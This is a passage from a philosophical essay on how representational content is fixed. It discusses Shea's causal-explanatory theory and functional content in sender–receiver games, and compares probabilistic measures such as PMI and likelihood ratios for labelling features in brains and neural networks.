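Artiga and Sebastián think that a theory of representation should explain why a state represents anything at all, as well as why it represents dogs rather than cats. They think picking one entry from a list addresses only the second question. Nearly everything with causes and effects carries information, so having a profile can't be what makes something a representation. Isaac accepts that natural information is everywhere, and thinks the distinction between signs and what they signify matters only when some organism uses the information. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that theories based on information need a notion of function, and that function might replace information altogether. A brain state may correlate best with a nearby cause, such as activity in the thalamus, while its function is to represent a face.

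Shea's theory, for example, uses the weakest notion of correlation, in which a state only has to change the probability of a condition. Among the conditions that a state correlates with in this way, its content is the one that directly contributes to a causal explanation of how natural selection or learning preserved the behaviour, or of how the system succeeds at its task.

In Shea's example, a rat sets off from a place in a maze while a certain cell in its brain is active, and it finds food, which reinforces the whole process. The cell's activity raises the probability that the rat is at that place, that there is a small black dot on the floor there, and that certain landmarks are visible at certain angles. Only the first condition directly explains the reward, because the route leads to food from that place. The dot and the landmarks explain it only if we add that they tend to occur at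 that place. On Shea's theory, the cell therefore represents the place even if its activity correlates better with the view. Function can deal with the distality problem in this way, while the purely probabilistic theories failed to.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel objected that such a weak notion of correlation needs strengthening, but said this is hard to do. A correlation coefficient depends on how often the signal was absent, and in an animal experiment it is hard to count how many times a tone *didn't* sound. Shea replies that the theory avoids this problem because it needs only the base rate and the posterior. (The same reply would protect D, R and L, but not S, N or phi.) The notion is too weak to determine content, so Shea adds causal facts about the task rather than a stronger correlation. Gallistel had suggested mutual information, which Shea thinks is useful for explaining why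 a brain processes information in one way rather than another, a different project from saying what its states represent.

This means the choice of relevance measure does not affect the theory, because the theory does not use the amount by which a state raises or lowers a probability.

Explaining the content of a state in the middle of a process takes more steps. Suppose one brain state correlates with the colour of surfaces and another with local motion, and together they produce a state that correlates with the direction in which an object is moving. The animal reaches for the object and gets a reward. Colour counts as the first state's content because it helps explain how the later state comes to correlate with the object's direction, even though colour does nothing to cause the reward. Many features in artificial networks are also intermediate states, so applying the theory to them requires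 knowing what later layers compute from them.

The idea also applies to training. Suppose training rewarded a network for the output "dog" on pictures of dogs, and a feature's activity increases that output. The dog in the picture then explains why training kept the connections, and a poodle matters to that explanation only because it is a dog. In a network that had to name breeds, training might keep the same activity because it helps to recognise poodles. The two features could have the same base rates, posteriors and likelihoods but different content.

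### Does "explains best" bring back degrees?

Shea says that whether something is a cause doesn't depend on anyone's interests. A frog survives because it has eaten a fly, and the fly's being black doesn't contribute to the frog's survival. But Shea allows that it may be unclear whether the cause is a fly or a flying nutritious object. If flies feed the frog slightly better than other insects do, we have to decide whether the difference is large enough to matter.

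Shea and colleagues' *functional content* makes such degrees explicit. They study games in which a sender signals the state of the world and a receiver acts on the signal. Signals have functional content only if a selection process keeps the arrangement stable. To calculate it, one takes each side's payoff in each state when the receiver acts on the signal, and subtracts the average payoff that side would get if the receiver ignored signals and always did whatever was best on average. States where either side gains nothing over this baseline get zero. For each of the others, one multiplies the smaller of the two gains by the state's probability given the signal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

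The definition allows for false signals. In one game, females gain 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality male and 1 from not mating. Half of the males that send a costly signal are high-quality, and females accept half of the males that send it. A female's average payoff is 1.5 when the sender is high-quality and 0.5 when he isn't, compared with a baseline of 1. The signal therefore means "high-quality male", and it is false half the time.

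Functional content can differ from the content that a probability measure picks out. Another game has three equally probable states but only two signals, and the first signal covers states 1 and 2. The receiver's response to it earns 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, against a baseline of 4. Only state 1 beats the baseline, so the functional content is "state 1". By both D and L, the content would be "state 1 or state 2" (D is 0.33 for the combination and 0.17 for state 1 alone). On the functional definition, the signal is false whenever state 2 obtains, even though the sender and receiver are doing as well as they can with two signals. Shea and colleagues overlook this when they call the mating game the first of their cases with false content.

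Now suppose the response earns 4.3 in state 2. The baseline is still 4, so state 2 contributes a gain of 0.3 and state 1 a gain of 3. The functional content becomes 91% state 1 and 9% state 2. In words, the content is "state 1 or state 2", so the signal is never false. Whether the 9% should count is the same kind of question as whether a feature's activity on a few cats should count.

The baseline matters even more. Usher's vulnerable animal is an example, if its senses count as the sender and its muscles as the receiver. Suppose that the animal loses 1 by fleeing and 50 by failing to flee from a hawk, and that hawks are around on 1% of occasions. An animal that never fled would lose 0.5 on average, which is the baseline. An animal that flees from a hawk loses 1, which is worse than the baseline, so the danger state has no functional content. Yet by fleeing whenever the state occurs, the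 animal cuts its average loss from 0.5 to about 0.1.

A more sensible baseline is what would have happened on the same occasion if the animal had ignored the state. Fleeing then gains 49 when there is a hawk and loses 1 when there is a harmless movement, so the content is "hawk", as Usher wanted. But in the three-state game, this baseline changes the content from "state 1" to "state 1 or state 2", with shares of 56% and 44%. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that their own baseline causes problems in some games with costly signals, suggest a more local one and leave the question open.

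So, at least in this version, we still have to choose among degrees, but the choice is now about what counts as a benefit and what to compare it with. Facts about selection or training can help settle that, whereas no fact about the probabilities could have settled whether to subtract or divide them. Multiplying by the posterior is not arbitrary here, since it accounts for how often each state contributes to the benefit.

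### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Someone who only wants to use a signal can start from the question they want to answer. Two such questions correspond to Eliasmith's two perspectives, the animal's and the neuroscientist's.

To predict the world from a signal, we need only the posterior. If our feature is active, the probability that the picture shows an animal is 95%, whatever the base rate was. The base rate matters when we ask how much we gain from the signal, and then the task can decide between D and R. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a picture shows a dog and sells for the base rate, 2 cents. Once we know that the feature is active, the ticket has an expected profit of 78 cents, which is D. Priced the same way, a "mammal" ticket has an expected profit of 84 cents and a "poodle" ticket only 8.9 cents. But if we can spend a whole dollar on tickets of one kind, we should compare the expected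 payout per dollar, which is R. It is $15 for mammals, $40 for dogs and $90 for poodles.

The likelihood is the right quantity for predicting the signal from the world, and it ranks labels in the same order as R and PMI. A researcher who wants to activate the feature should use pictures of poodles. Phi is better for predicting the feature's activity across the whole dataset, including the pictures that leave it inactive, for the reason given earlier about squared error.

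For comparing datasets with different base rates, L is the natural choice, because L for "dog" stayed at 196 when we changed the share of dogs. To predict what the feature's activity will indicate elsewhere, we can therefore multiply the new odds of a dog by 196. Assuming that D or R stays fixed gives the wrong answer:

| New base rate of dogs | Correct posterior, from L | If D stayed at 0.78 | If R stayed at 40 |
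|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16% | 78% | 4% |
| 10% | 96% | 88% | 400% |

This works for "dog" only if the mix of other pictures stays roughly the same. L is the right measure for transferring the result, but that doesn't make it the right one for choosing a label.

Researchers can sometimes choose the measure by experiment. Isaac describes work by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who represented each word by a list of numbers showing which other words tend to appear near it. They varied how they calculated and compared the lists, then tested the results on tasks such as picking synonyms in an English exam. The best lists used *positive PMI*, which replaces every negative value with zero. Lists of posteriors did worse under every method of comparison, probably because words such as "the" have a high posterior near almost every word and so make all the lists look alike.

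Isaac agrees with the spirit of Godfrey-Smith's remark but thinks this result favours PMI as the measure of content, which seems too strong. Ordinary PMI, the version Skyrms uses, did worst of all the representations Bullinaria and Levy tried. Isaac attributes this to rare words, whose frequencies are unreliable in a limited collection of text. That may be right, but then the result supports using positive PMI to compare words in limited data, not treating PMI as the content of every signal.

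### Does content then depend on the interpreter?

If each purpose has its own measure, a feature could represent animals for one researcher and poodles for another. This is harmless when researchers are only labelling features, but it looks wrong for minds. Whether a predator has mistaken a dronefly for a bee shouldn't depend on why somebody is studying it. The account also risks being circular, because purposes are themselves about things, so a theory that uses an interpreter's purposes to explain content already assumes some content.

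The philosopher Frances Egan holds that the brain's computations are objective, but that the content we assign to them is a gloss that serves our explanatory interests. She argues that Shea's theory also relies on such interests to single out one of the many correlations. Shea replies that causal facts determine which correlation is singled out, and that even if causal facts in biology depended on observers, content would be no less objective than any other property biologists study.

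Another reply is that a fact can be relative and still objective. Scarantino applies this to the background data that determine how much a signal changes a probability. A car's speed is relative to an observer, a tree is climbable relative to a squirrel, and, in an example from Dretske, a person weighs less on the moon than on earth. Likewise, it is an objective fact that "dog" scores highest once someone has specified a dataset, a threshold, a list of candidates and a measure.

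This answers the charge that anything goes, but it means that nobody can say what a feature represents without naming a purpose, just as nobody can say how fast a car is moving without a frame of reference. The purposes also need some limits, since one could invent a purpose to suit any label. Brössel asks pluralists about confirmation for criteria that exclude pointless measures, and pluralists about content need such criteria too.

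Whether a tree is climbable depends on the squirrel that climbs it, not on the zoologist who watches. Stegmann reads Ruth Millikan's account of natural signs in a similar way: a correlation counts only if it was strong enough to have influenced how some organism uses the sign, through learning or natural selection. If content depends on the user's purpose rather than the interpreter's interests, the account avoids the circularity, provided that we can describe the use without mentioning content. For an animal's danger state, the user is the animal. A feature in a network has two users, the later layers that compute with its activity and the researcher who reads its label. These users may need different measures.
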